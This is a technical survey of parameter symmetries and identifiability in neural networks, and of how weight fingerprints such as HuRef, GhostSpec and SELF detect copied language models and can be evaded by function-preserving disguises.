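Random real numbers meet these conditions with probability 1. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) object that practitioners would hardly call such a network typical, because the conditions require every bias to be nonzero and every neuron to connect to every neuron in the next layer. Llama's matrices have no biases. Rounding also breaks the condition on ratios. A bfloat16 number is a power of two multiplied by an integer no greater than 255, so dividing the larger of two weights by the smaller gives a fraction with a denominator of at most 255. The theorem rules out denominators up to 400 even for a layer of two neurons. A statement that holds for almost all real numbers may therefore not cover any stored model, although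 failing the conditions doesn't create new symmetries.

Vlačić and Bölcskei look for the weakest possible condition. Whatever σ is, a layer must not contain two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases, because only the sum of their outgoing weights then matters. Whether this is enough depends on the exact shape of σ. It isn't enough for the clipped ReLU, ρ(x) = min(1, max(0, x)), which satisfies

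ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1)

so two neurons can replace one although no two of the three are identical. Yet Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that there are functions as close as one likes to the clipped ReLU for which the condition is enough. A theorem about one σ therefore can't be carried over to another that looks almost the same. Theirs leaves out unbounded functions such as ReLU, and SiLU and GELU are unbounded too.

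### Reading a ReLU network off its folds

A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined along folds. Rolnick and Kording (2020) showed how the folds determine the weights, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) builds on their approach.

With two inputs and one hidden layer, the neuron c·ReLU(a·x + b) is zero on one side of the line a·x + b = 0 and slopes on the other, so the output has a fold along that line. The position of the fold gives a and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope across it gives the product ca. The output doesn't determine how the size of that product is divided between a and c, because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU.

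In a deeper network, the input to a second-layer neuron has folds, so the neuron's own fold bends wherever it crosses one of them. The folds that never bend belong to the first layer. The angle of each bend depends on how strongly the first-layer neuron feeds the second-layer one. The same reasoning applies to later layers, but only if every neuron leaves a visible fold and the relevant folds cross.

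A fold doesn't show which side of it the neuron is active on. Both c·ReLU(a·x + b) and c·ReLU(−a·x − b) have the same fold and the same change in slope. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, they differ by c(a·x + b), which has no fold. Switching the active side of one neuron usually changes the network's output by this difference, but the differences from switching several neurons can cancel.

### Hidden symmetries

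*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an example with three neurons. These two networks have the same output everywhere:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

At (3, 0), for instance, both give −5. The second network reverses every neuron of the first, which no reordering or positive scaling can do. Mathematicians call this a hidden symmetry, and it is function-preserving but not an exact symmetry. The networks compute the same function because the three input rows, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero, so the leftover terms reduce to a constant that the output bias absorbs. Randomly chosen rows would almost never add up to zero.

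The example also contradicts a statement in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, who report an earlier theorem as ruling out further symmetries in ReLU networks with one hidden layer unless two neurons share a fold line. The network here has a further symmetry even though its three fold lines are all different.

Like ReLU, SiLU and GELU satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so the two formulas still agree if either function replaces ReLU. The ungated MLPs of older transformers can therefore have hidden symmetries of this kind, but only for special weights.

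In deeper ReLU networks, hidden symmetries can occur over whole regions of weight space. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of first-layer ReLUs and therefore never negative. The neuron always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. It still outputs zero after small changes to its incoming weights, so a randomly chosen network has a nonzero probability of containing such a neuron. SiLU is zero only when its input is zero, so a SiLU neuron can't become inactive in this way, although its output can become negligible.

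The positive results for deep ReLU networks are weaker than those for tanh. According to Zhao and colleagues, Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider, and Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) studied networks whose layers are all wider than the input. Both proved that a set of weights with positive probability has no hidden symmetries, which is a much weaker result than proving it for almost all weights. In experiments, Grigsby and colleagues found that wider networks were more likely to be free of hidden symmetries and deeper ones less likely. Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, also stress that an architecture can have some identifiable weights even if its typical weights are not identifiable. They describe all the weights equivalent to those of a typical network, but only for three-layer networks with a bottleneck.

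### Attention blocks

For attention without position information, the list is complete. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that two attention blocks agree on all sequences of vectors only if one can be turned into the other by reordering heads and applying invertible matrices between W_Q and W_K and between W_V and W_O. Their theorem has two main conditions:

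- In every head, the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V have the full rank k. Otherwise some of the head's weights have no effect and could be anything.
- No two heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K. Two heads that did would attend to the same tokens with the same strength, and only the sum of their W_O W_V products would matter.

The central step is to show that heads are independent. If several heads with different query-key products add up to zero on every sequence, then each has W_O W_V = 0, so no combination of other heads can reproduce the output of a given head.

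Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for RoPE in 2026. They multiplied out the softmax denominators, which left a sum of exponentials that must equal zero for every input, and used the theory of such sums to show that the heads are again independent. Under similar conditions, the only freedom between W_Q and W_K is then one rotation angle and one scale per coordinate pair.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover grouped-query attention or the causal mask, which stops tokens in a decoder from attending to later ones. It extends easily to grouped queries, because writing out each shared key and value matrix once per query head turns the block into an ordinary one. An extension to the causal mask seems plausible, because the last token still attends to all the others, but it would need its own proof.

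### The gate-up conjecture

Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that reordering the rows of G in a gated MLP generally changes the output unless the rows of U are reordered in the same way. One of their tests for shared ancestry depends on whether this is true.

For a single MLP with SiLU, Fefferman and Markel's use of complex numbers leads to a short proof. Assume that no row of G is zero and that no two rows are equal or opposite. If reordering G alone preserved the output, subtracting the two versions would give

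Σ SiLU(gᵢ·x) Mᵢ x = 0 for every x

Here gᵢ is row i of G. A neuron's row of U and column of D multiply to give a matrix, and Mᵢ is the difference between the matrices paired with gᵢ before and after the reordering. Set x = tv for a fixed vector v and let t be complex. The points nearest zero where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) becomes infinite are z = ±πi. As t moves away from zero along the imaginary axis, the term with the largest |gᵢ·v| reaches one of these points first, while all the others are still finite. The other terms can't cancel it, so Mᵢv must be zero for that i. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that Mᵢv = 0 for every i. Since this holds for almost every v, every Mᵢ is zero. Gate rows can therefore move only between neurons whose rows of U and columns of D are the same apart from scaling.

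The argument implies that two MLPs with equal outputs and no redundant neurons can differ only by the listed symmetries and by sign reversals of gate rows. Reversing the sign of gᵢ changes neuron i's contribution by (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) times its column of D, where uᵢ is its row of U. These changes must cancel across neurons for the outputs to stay equal. They would cancel, for example, between two neurons if each one's gate row equalled the other's up row and their columns of D were opposite, but that would be a strange coincidence in a trained model.

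The proof covers one MLP that receives arbitrary vectors. The test needs the claim to hold inside a complete model, where a copyist can change other layers at the same time, and that remains unproved. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list every output-preserving transformation of a realistic model. As a partial check, they replaced the MLPs in Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time with randomly initialized ones trained to reproduce the old outputs. The test still linked the model to Llama 2. They argue that if other equivalent weights existed, retraining would be as likely to find them as the originals. This gives some reassurance that training won't arrive at different equivalent weights by accident, but a copyist could construct weights that training would never reach.

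### Complete transformers

The theorems about single blocks don't by themselves prove a theorem about the whole model. Two models with equal final scores can have different blocks, since one might do in layer 5 what the other does in layer 6. A proof would have to show that equal scores force the residual streams to agree after every block, up to one rotation. It would also have to work for sequences from a finite vocabulary, whereas the existing proofs let the inputs vary continuously. In their 2024 paper, Tran and colleagues leave the full symmetry group of even one transformer block to future work. In 2026, Tran and colleagues wrote that they knew of no complete description across the layers of a deep model. The list is therefore not proved complete for a Llama-type model with RoPE, RMSNorm and gated MLPs.

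Even a completeness theorem would probably have exceptions. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), almost all weights of several practical architectures are identifiable, but weights that come from a smaller model inside the architecture usually have extra symmetries. A model enlarged by duplicating neurons has weights of this kind.

The last layer is easier. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the final-layer vectors of two models that behave identically differ only by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. The reason is simple if both models have the same width and produce the same raw scores. Let h and h′ be their final normalized vectors, with γ folded into F and F′. Then Fh = F′h′ for every input. F has many more rows than columns, and its columns are independent in practice, so h = Mh′ for one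 fixed matrix M.

RMSNorm restricts M further because it gives both vectors length √d, apart from the effect of ε. M therefore preserves the length of every h′ that occurs, and each h′ gives one linear equation for the entries of MᵀM − I. With enough varied vectors, these equations force that matrix to be zero, so M is a rotation or reflection. Behaviour therefore fixes F up to the rotation already on the list, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers match.

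### What queries and test sets can establish

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final projection matrix of two deployed OpenAI models, up to symmetry, through ordinary paid access. They did not recover the rest of either network, and the uniqueness theorems for tanh and ReLU networks give no practical way to do so, because they assume that one knows the output for every input with unlimited precision.

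An examiner who has both weight files can check for a listed symmetry directly, without any such theorem. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives invariants for the nonlinear networks it studies, and these match for two sets of weights if and only if a symmetry connects them. A mismatch in such invariants rules out the symmetries considered, but without a completeness theorem it doesn't rule out that some other transformation was used to disguise the weights.

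A comparison of outputs covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. If a token never appears in the test set, its row of E can hold any numbers. In a model of width 4,096, a test set with fewer than 4,096 token positions in total also leaves some weights in every MLP undetermined. The vectors that enter the MLP cannot span the whole space, so adding a vector perpendicular to all of them to any row of G keeps every test score the same but can change outputs for other inputs. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetries" for changes that preserve the output only on given data.

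Much larger test sets still don't fully determine the weights. Llama 3.1-8B has about 7.5 billion weights outside F, and with F held fixed, each token position imposes at most 4,096 conditions on them. Below roughly 1.8 million positions, there are fewer conditions than weights, even after subtracting the degrees of freedom from the listed symmetries, so the weights can generally change in other ways without changing the model's outputs at those positions.

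Approximate agreement constrains the weights even less, because very different weights can give nearly the same function. For x between −1 and 1, 100·tanh(0.01x) and 50·tanh(0.02x) differ by at most 0.0001, but no reordering or sign flip turns one set of weights into the other.

Two models that agree on a test set behave alike on those inputs, but they may still compute different functions. Nor does agreement show shared ancestry, since an independent model trained on the other's outputs can also agree closely. Raw scores that match to within rounding error on thousands of varied prompts would be hard to explain without copying, but that judgement depends on how closely independent models match in practice, which none of these theorems covers.

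## Computing statistics that symmetries leave unchanged

An examiner doesn't need to undo a copyist's changes if they compare only invariants, which are quantities those changes cannot alter. If two files hold the same model in different coordinates, every invariant agrees to within rounding. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the invariants should still be close. A useful invariant must also differ between independent models, which is harder to check.

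### Singular values of a single matrix

Rotating a matrix's outputs leaves its spectrum unchanged, and so does rotating its inputs, because a rotation maps the unit circle to itself. Reordering rows or columns also leaves the spectrum unchanged, but stretching a single row or column usually changes it.

This is easy to check by hand for a 2×2 matrix. The squares of the two singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. For the first matrix below, the sum is 10 and the product is 3, so the singular values are 3 and 1. The rotation is about 53 degrees, with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8.

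| Change | Rows of the matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Rows swapped | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| Inputs rotated | (0.4, 2.2) and (−1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| First row doubled | (4, 2) and (1, 2) | 4.84 and 1.24 |
| γ changed from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) | (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) | 4.56 and 0.66 |
| Same, after folding γ | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |

When the copyist changes γ to (2, 0.5), he divides the columns of the matrix by the same numbers, which changes its spectrum. Folding γ back into the matrix removes this change, so an examiner should fold γ in both files before computing any spectrum. A few models, such as Google's Gemma, store γ minus one, so the examiner has to add one before folding.

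After folding, G is the only matrix inside the blocks of a SiLU-gated model whose singular values are unchanged by every symmetry on the list. Reordering neurons and rotating the residual stream turn the folded matrix GΓ into PGΓRᵀ, which has the same singular values. Rescaling neurons can change the singular values of U and D, changing the value basis can change those of W_V and W_O, and rescaling RoPE pairs can change those of W_Q and W_K.

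### Products in which the changes cancel

The matrices that fail this test come in pairs, and the change to one matrix of a pair always undoes the change to the other. Multiplying the two together removes both. If the copyist replaces W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K, then

(AW_Q)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀW_K

This holds for any invertible A, so it also holds for the few that RoPE allows. Similarly, (W_O A⁻¹)(AW_V) = W_O W_V. In the MLP, let C be the diagonal matrix that rescales the neurons. Then (DC⁻¹)(CU) = DU, and reordering the neurons only reorders the terms summed in this product. The product DG is less useful because nothing cancels the C⁻¹ in DC⁻¹G.

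Each of these products is a d × d matrix. If all the heads are stacked into one tall W_Q and one tall W_K, W_QᵀW_K is the sum of the heads' products, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Under grouped-query attention, the examiner first repeats each key matrix once for every query head that uses it. If a model normalizes its queries and keys, the copyist can change the sum by rescaling each head separately, so the examiner has to compute each head's product separately and rescale it to a standard size.

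With γ folded into the weights, rotating the residual stream by R still turns each product M into RMRᵀ. This changes the individual entries but preserves the singular values.

### HuRef and how it failed

HuRef, a fingerprint that Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this last rotation as well. A fingerprint here is a set of numbers computed from a model in order to recognise it and its descendants. HuRef multiplies each product by the embedding matrix on both sides. A rotation turns E into ERᵀ, so in a model without normalization scales

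(ERᵀ)(RW_QᵀW_K Rᵀ)(ERᵀ)ᵀ = E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ

The result has one row and one column per token. Entry (i, j) is the score that token i's query and token j's key would have if both were computed directly from E, without RoPE's rotation. The tokenizer fixes which token each row and column represents, so the examiner can compare two models entry by entry with ordinary cosine similarity, without aligning them first. HuRef has three such terms, one for query and key, one for value and output, and one for the MLP. Zhu and colleagues infer from HuRef's experiments that the MLP term uses the gate and down matrices.

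Zhu and colleagues broke all three terms by rotating the residual stream and putting in new normalization scales. They compared several models with Llama-2-7B:

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Query-key | Value-output | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, a fine-tuned copy | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Three independent models | 0.088 to 0.129 | −0.009 to 0.025 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
| Llama-2-7B itself, disguised | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
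| Vicuna, disguised | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

The scores of a copy that computes the same function as the original fell from 1 to about 0.1 or less. Its query-key score is below those of all three independent models. Its other two scores are slightly above the independent models' range, but the gap is too small to be convincing with only three models for comparison.

The cause is the unfolded γ. A copyist who folds γ, rotates and then divides by a new γ′ stores

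W_Q′ = W_QΓRᵀΓ′⁻¹

and treats W_K in the same way. HuRef's query-key term then becomes

E S W_QᵀW_K Sᵀ Eᵀ, with S = RᵀΓ′⁻¹RΓ

The R's don't cancel because Γ′⁻¹ is between them. The value-output and MLP terms contain this factor only once, because W_O and D write to the residual stream and have no γ to fold. Zhu and colleagues' formulas include extra scales on W_O and D, which contradicts their table of transformations. Their MLP term also needs D transposed for the shapes to match. Correcting these errors would not make the terms invariant.

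How badly they fail depends on γ′. If every entry of γ′ is 1, then S is Γ, and the term is distorted only as much as the original scales were uneven. For other choices, the cosine similarity between RᵀΓ′⁻¹R and the identity matrix equals the mean of the entries of 1/γ′ divided by their root mean square, for any rotation R. A nearly constant γ′ therefore causes little distortion. If each positive entry of γ′ is matched by a negative entry of the same magnitude, the cosine is zero.

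### Repairing HuRef by folding first

Zhu and colleagues leave HuRef broken and propose a different test, but the algebra suggests a simple repair. The examined file contains γ′, so the examiner can fold it back in. This gives W_Q′Γ′ = W_QΓRᵀ, from which γ′ has disappeared. Using folded matrices throughout, the disguised model's query-key term is

(ERᵀ)(RΓW_Qᵀ)(W_KΓRᵀ)(REᵀ) = E ΓW_QᵀW_KΓ Eᵀ

For a vocabulary of v tokens, the four brackets have shapes v × d, d × k, k × d and d × v, so their product is a v × v matrix. It no longer contains R or γ′. Folding the reference model gives the right-hand side directly, so the disguised copy should again score 1, apart from rounding. The value-output term becomes E W_O W_VΓ Eᵀ, with only W_V folded.

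The MLP term needs another correction because, even after folding, rescaling individual neurons changes DG. A copyist could therefore alter this term without changing the output. The test by Zhu and colleagues would not have revealed this, because they multiplied all the neurons in a layer by the same constant, and a common positive factor does not change cosine similarity. Using the up matrix instead gives E DUΓ Eᵀ, which neither kind of rescaling changes.

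These repairs come from derivations rather than experiments. They guarantee that an exact copy will match, but not that a copy will still score high after long training. The scores for independent models would have to be measured again.

### GhostSpec

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, leave out the embedding matrix and instead compare the singular values of the query-key and value-output products in each layer. This works even if the two models have different vocabularies. To compute their fingerprint, GhostSpec, they keep the largest singular values and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They then average the squared differences between the two models' lists.

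The number of singular values it keeps is the effective rank, which measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's strength. The effective rank equals e to the power of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. It is n for n equal singular values, and about 1.75 for the values 3 and 1.

Weyl's inequality gives a reason to expect spectra to change little during fine-tuning. Adding a matrix Δ to W shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of Δ, so small updates move the spectrum only slightly. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values, and GhostSpec discards many of those.

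GhostSpec converts δ, the average difference across matched layers, into a score of 1/(1 + e^(1000(δ − 0.00371))). A perfect match therefore scores 0.976, not 1, and Wang and colleagues count anything above 0.85 as related. Against Llama-2-7B, Vicuna scored 0.976 and Llemma 0.953. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant, scored 0.889. Two independent models, OPT-6.7B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.503 and 0.000. On 55 pairs the method reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean no missed relatives and no false matches. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold on those same pairs, which inflates the F1 score, but the method also classified 12 new pairs correctly. Computing the fingerprint of an 8-billion-parameter model took 132 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

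Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of disguise. The first, permuting the hidden neurons of the MLPs, could not have changed GhostSpec's score because GhostSpec doesn't use the MLP weights. The second, rotating and rescaling the attention matrices, did test the method. A version of the fingerprint that used the spectra of the individual matrices gave the disguised copy a score of only 0.26, while GhostSpec gave it 0.976, its maximum.

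They describe their query-key change as compatible with RoPE, but their proof multiplies queries by keys without applying RoPE first, so it shows only that the change preserves the output of a model without position encoding. Their matrix is "doubly block-diagonal", which may mean one 2 × 2 block per RoPE pair. Even then, the change is compatible with RoPE only if each block is a rotation combined with a scaling. The change they applied in practice probably did preserve the output exactly, because a separate comparison of internal activations gave a rescaled Llama-2-7B a score of 1.0000, higher than any fine-tuned model's.

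Anyone implementing GhostSpec also has to check how the file stores its matrices. The main text and the appendix use opposite layouts, so they write the products in opposite orders. With the wrong order, the query-key product is W_QW_Kᵀ, and a change of basis turns it into AW_QW_KᵀA⁻¹, which generally has different singular values.

### SELF

The matrix W_QW_Kᵀ is still useful because the symmetry doesn't change its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a square matrix N is a number λ for which Nv = λv for some nonzero vector v. If Nv = λv, then ANA⁻¹ maps Av to λAv, so N and ANA⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues.

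*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) combines singular values and eigenvalues. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the 256 largest eigenvalues, by magnitude, of W_QW_Kᵀ. It scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists. Both lists describe the same matrix, because the nonzero eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ are also those of W_QᵀW_K. The eigenvalues still add information because, unlike the singular values, they depend on how the matrix's input directions relate to its output directions.

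The distance threshold is 24, which is an average difference of about 0.006 across 4,096 numbers, while a typical entry is around 0.06. In the main comparison, every descendant of Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had a distance below 21, and every independent model was above 34. A Sheared-LLaMA model straight after pruning, without further training, reached 23.25, only 0.75 below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested disguises on OPT-1.3B. Reordering the residual coordinates changed the fingerprint by 0.0049, and multiplying W_Q and W_K in eight layers by random invertible matrices changed it by 0.0259. The largest change in any output score was under 0.001. OPT adds position embeddings to its input and doesn't use RoPE, so the query-key changes preserve its attention scores exactly. On Llama2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, the same random matrices would alter the attention scores and damage the model.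 SELF would still recognise the result, because its invariants cancel any invertible matrix, but the test doesn't show whether such a disguise is possible on RoPE models.

The paper reports no test with a function-preserving rotation and new normalization scales, but one of its pruning tests comes close. In that test, Llama2-7B was pruned with *SliceGPT*, which folds γ and rotates the residual stream before deleting directions. The distance stayed below 24 even when a quarter of the model was removed. Part of that distance may come from γ, which is separate in the original model but folded in the pruned one.

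SELF also avoids a problem with how HuRef samples tokens. A full table for 32,000 tokens has about a billion entries, so in practice HuRef uses only a sample. Zhang and colleagues warn that an accuser can choose the sample to make unrelated models look similar. If HuRef's terms are used as evidence, both sides should agree on the tokens, or on a random rule for drawing them, before anyone computes a score.

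### The gate spectrum

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses G alone. It computes the effective rank of G's 128 largest singular values in each layer, divides the layers into eight groups by depth, and averages the ranks within each group. The resulting eight numbers represent the model, and the similarity of two models is the squared Pearson correlation between their lists.

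They chose G because it separated models better than U or D in their experiments. The symmetries give a stronger reason, since a copyist can change the spectra of U and D by rescaling neurons. Wang and colleagues found that these spectra also separate fine-tuned from independent models, but the spectra are unreliable against a copyist who knows about the rescaling.

On 29 pairs, ordinary derivatives scored at least 0.973 and unrelated models at most 0.229. Pruned, quantized and distilled versions scored at least 0.911. The distilled model began from Qwen weights, so it shares ancestry with the model it matched. On a larger set of 120 pairs, however, with 64 singular values per layer and a threshold of 0.9, the method found 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones.

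He and colleagues deliberately altered the strongest singular directions of G, but didn't try any permutation, rotation or replacement of γ. One alteration lowered the similarity to 0.891, just below the 0.9 threshold, and raised perplexity by 3.1%. Replacing γ would be a less damaging attack. The fingerprint uses G as stored, so a copyist could choose a different γ′ in each layer and reshape the profile across depth without changing the output. Folding γ into G first would prevent this. GhostSpec and SELF need the same precaution, as neither description includes folding.

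Evading a fingerprint by deliberately training against it seems to be harder. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B to move it away from its own SELF fingerprint, and the distance stayed below 17 even when the model had become useless. But the loss they used was one divided by the distance, so its gradient shrank as the distance grew. A second attack avoided this problem by training the model directly towards the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. It moved the model a distance of only about 6 from the original, while perplexity on one benchmark rose to 4,071.

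### Which statistic survives which change

The entries in this table follow from the algebra above and apply to a Llama-type model with RoPE, SiLU and separate E and F. Someone who copies a model and rotates its residual stream must fold or replace γ, so a statistic that depends on the stored γ generally changes under rotation too.

| Statistic | Reordering neurons or heads | Rescaling or changing basis inside a block | Replacing γ | Rotating the residual stream |
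|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity of U | no | no | no | no |
| Singular values of G, as stored | yes | yes | no | no |
| Singular values of G, folded | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singular values of U, W_Q, W_K or W_V, folded | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Singular values of W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, as stored | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same products, folded | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HuRef's attention terms, as published | yes | yes | no | no |
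| HuRef's attention terms, folded | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HuRef's MLP term, folded | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same term with U in place of G, folded | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### What spectra leave out

In Llama 3.1-8B, G has 58.7 million entries per layer but only 4,096 singular values. This spectrum discards the rest of the information in the matrix, which concerns directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has the same singular values as the one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), but reordering neurons and rotating the residual stream can't turn one into the other. Equal spectra therefore don't prove that a symmetry connects two models.

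The directions also contain the clearest trace of the random seed. If two large m × d matrices are filled with independent random numbers of standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is close to zero, but their spectra are almost identical, because the singular values of any such matrix are spread in the same way between about s(√m − √d) and s(√m + √d). For the shape of G in Llama 3.1-8B, that range is 56s to 184s. At initialization, the spectrum therefore depends on a matrix's shape and scale and hardly at all on its seed. Later differences between the spectra of independent models arise in training, and they may be small if the data and settings are the same.

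The published tests hardly address this. The unrelated pairs listed in the three spectral papers come from different model families, which usually differ in data and training settings as well as in seed. He and colleagues checked pairs whose gate matrices have the same shape and whose depths match. The separation remained good, so shape alone doesn't explain their results, but shared data and training settings might. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from separate initializations. This pair would make a good test, but Zhu and colleagues compared the two models only with other statistics.

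Some results suggest that the concern is real. In SELF's comparison of unrelated models, the nearest neighbour of Cerebras-GPT-1.3B is GPT2-Large, which has a similar design. But the nearest neighbour of Pythia-6.9B is InternLM2.5-7B, a much later model from another developer, so design isn't the only influence. A second version of GhostSpec compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer. It gave the unrelated models Qwen2.5-3B and MiniMA-3B a score of 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61. The main version, which compares the singular values themselves, gave the same pair 0.0000.

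Reducing a model to eight numbers makes such coincidences more likely. If the eight averages in the gate fingerprint were independent random noise, two unrelated models would exceed a squared correlation of 0.9 about once in 3,000 pairs. He and colleagues found this in 4 of 90 pairs. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spectra, so the eight numbers follow a smooth curve, and two smooth curves can easily have similar shapes.

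HuRef's terms keep the directions because the tokens give both models a common frame of reference, but long training changes these terms more. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues reprint, HuRef's similarity to Llama 2 fell to 0.255 for CodeLlama after 500 billion tokens of further training, and to 0.226 for Llemma after 700 billion. SELF gave both models a score of about 12.7, roughly half its threshold.

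An examiner can also keep the directions of G without using tokens. Multiplying the folded matrix by its own transpose gives GΓ²Gᵀ, which contains the length of every neuron's row and the angles between rows. This product doesn't change when the residual stream is rotated, and it determines the folded G up to such a rotation. But reordering the neurons reorders its rows and columns, so the examiner must match the neurons before comparing two of these matrices.

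## Undoing neuron and head reordering by matching

A shuffled layer still contains all its original neurons, so the examiner can restore their order by finding each reference neuron's counterpart in the examined model. If the examined model is a copy, this usually works almost perfectly and takes little computing time. But matching algorithms return a pairing even for two independent models, so the examiner has to check whether the pairing is evidence of copying.

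### One layer as an assignment problem

Suppose an MLP has three hidden neurons. Someone shuffles them in a copy and trains the copy slightly further, without changing the residual stream's coordinates. The table gives the dot product of each reference neuron's row of G with each examined neuron's row.

| | Examined 1: (3, 3) | Examined 2: (−1, 2) | Examined 3: (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1: (4, 2) | 18 | 0 | 16 |
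| Reference 2: (2, 3) | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Reference 3: (−1, 3) | 6 | 7 | −4 |

The assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and each column with the largest possible sum. If we take the largest entry, 18, first, the best remaining choices are 8 and 7, for a total of 33. The best pairing uses 16, 15 and 7, for a total of 38, and the other four pairings total 26 or less. Reference neurons 1, 2 and 3 therefore correspond to examined neurons 3, 1 and 2.

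This pairing also brings the weights as close together as possible. Reordering rows doesn't change their lengths, so a larger total of dot products means a smaller total of squared differences. The squared differences total 6 for the best pairing and 16 for the next best.

An examiner can try all six orders of three neurons, but not every order of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP of Llama 3.1-8B. The Hungarian algorithm and its faster successors find the best pairing of m neurons exactly, in at most about m³ steps. For this MLP that is about 3 trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

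Once γ is folded in, G is the safest matrix to match on because a copyist can't rescale its rows. U and D can also help if the examiner multiplies the cosine similarity of two neurons' up rows by that of their down columns. Rescaling a neuron by a negative number flips the sign of both cosines, so their product stays the same.

### Weight matching, one layer at a time

Comparing rows assumes that the columns already correspond. In a plain network, where each hidden layer feeds directly into the next, shuffling one layer reorders the columns of the next layer's matrix, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. They also show that no efficient algorithm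 can guarantee a total within a fixed factor of the best one, under the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

Their weight matching algorithm settles for an approximate solution:

1. Start with every layer of the examined model in its given order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the orders of its two neighbours fixed. Build a table of similarities between the layer's neurons in the two models, counting both incoming and outgoing weights.
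3. Solve the assignment problem for this table and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Do the same for the remaining layers in random order, then make further passes until nothing changes.

Let A_in and A_out be the reference model's matrices into and out of the layer, and B_in and B_out those of the examined model. If P_before and P_after are the current permutations of the neighbouring layers, the table in step 2 is

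S = A_in P_before B_inᵀ + A_outᵀ P_after B_out

A small example from Ainsworth and colleagues shows why one pass isn't enough. Each network has one input, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons, with no activation function. The example contains a small constant, set to 0.1 here.

| Weights | Reference | Examined |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 1 and 1.1 | 1 and 1.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
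| Layer 2 to output | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

For input x, the reference network outputs x, using only the first neuron of each layer. The examined network outputs 1.1x, using only the second neuron of each layer. The two neurons therefore need to be swapped within both layers, although the incoming weights of layer 1 already look perfectly aligned.

The algorithm starts with layer 1, where keeping the order scores 2.31 and swapping scores 2.2, so it keeps the order. In layer 2, swapping raises the score from 0.1 to 1, so it swaps. This changes the table for layer 1, where keeping the order now scores 2.21 and swapping scores 3.2. The algorithm therefore swaps layer 1 on the second pass, and after that nothing changes. Averaging the two aligned networks gives 1.05x. A single front-to-back pass that uses only incoming weights swaps nothing, and averaging those networks gives about 0.55x.

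Every change raises the total similarity, and there are only finitely many orders, so the algorithm must stop. It stops at a local optimum, where reordering any one layer brings no improvement but reordering several together still might. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged two ResNet50 image classifiers, the merged model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was about 7% if they stopped after one pass and 51.01% if they ran the algorithm until nothing changed.

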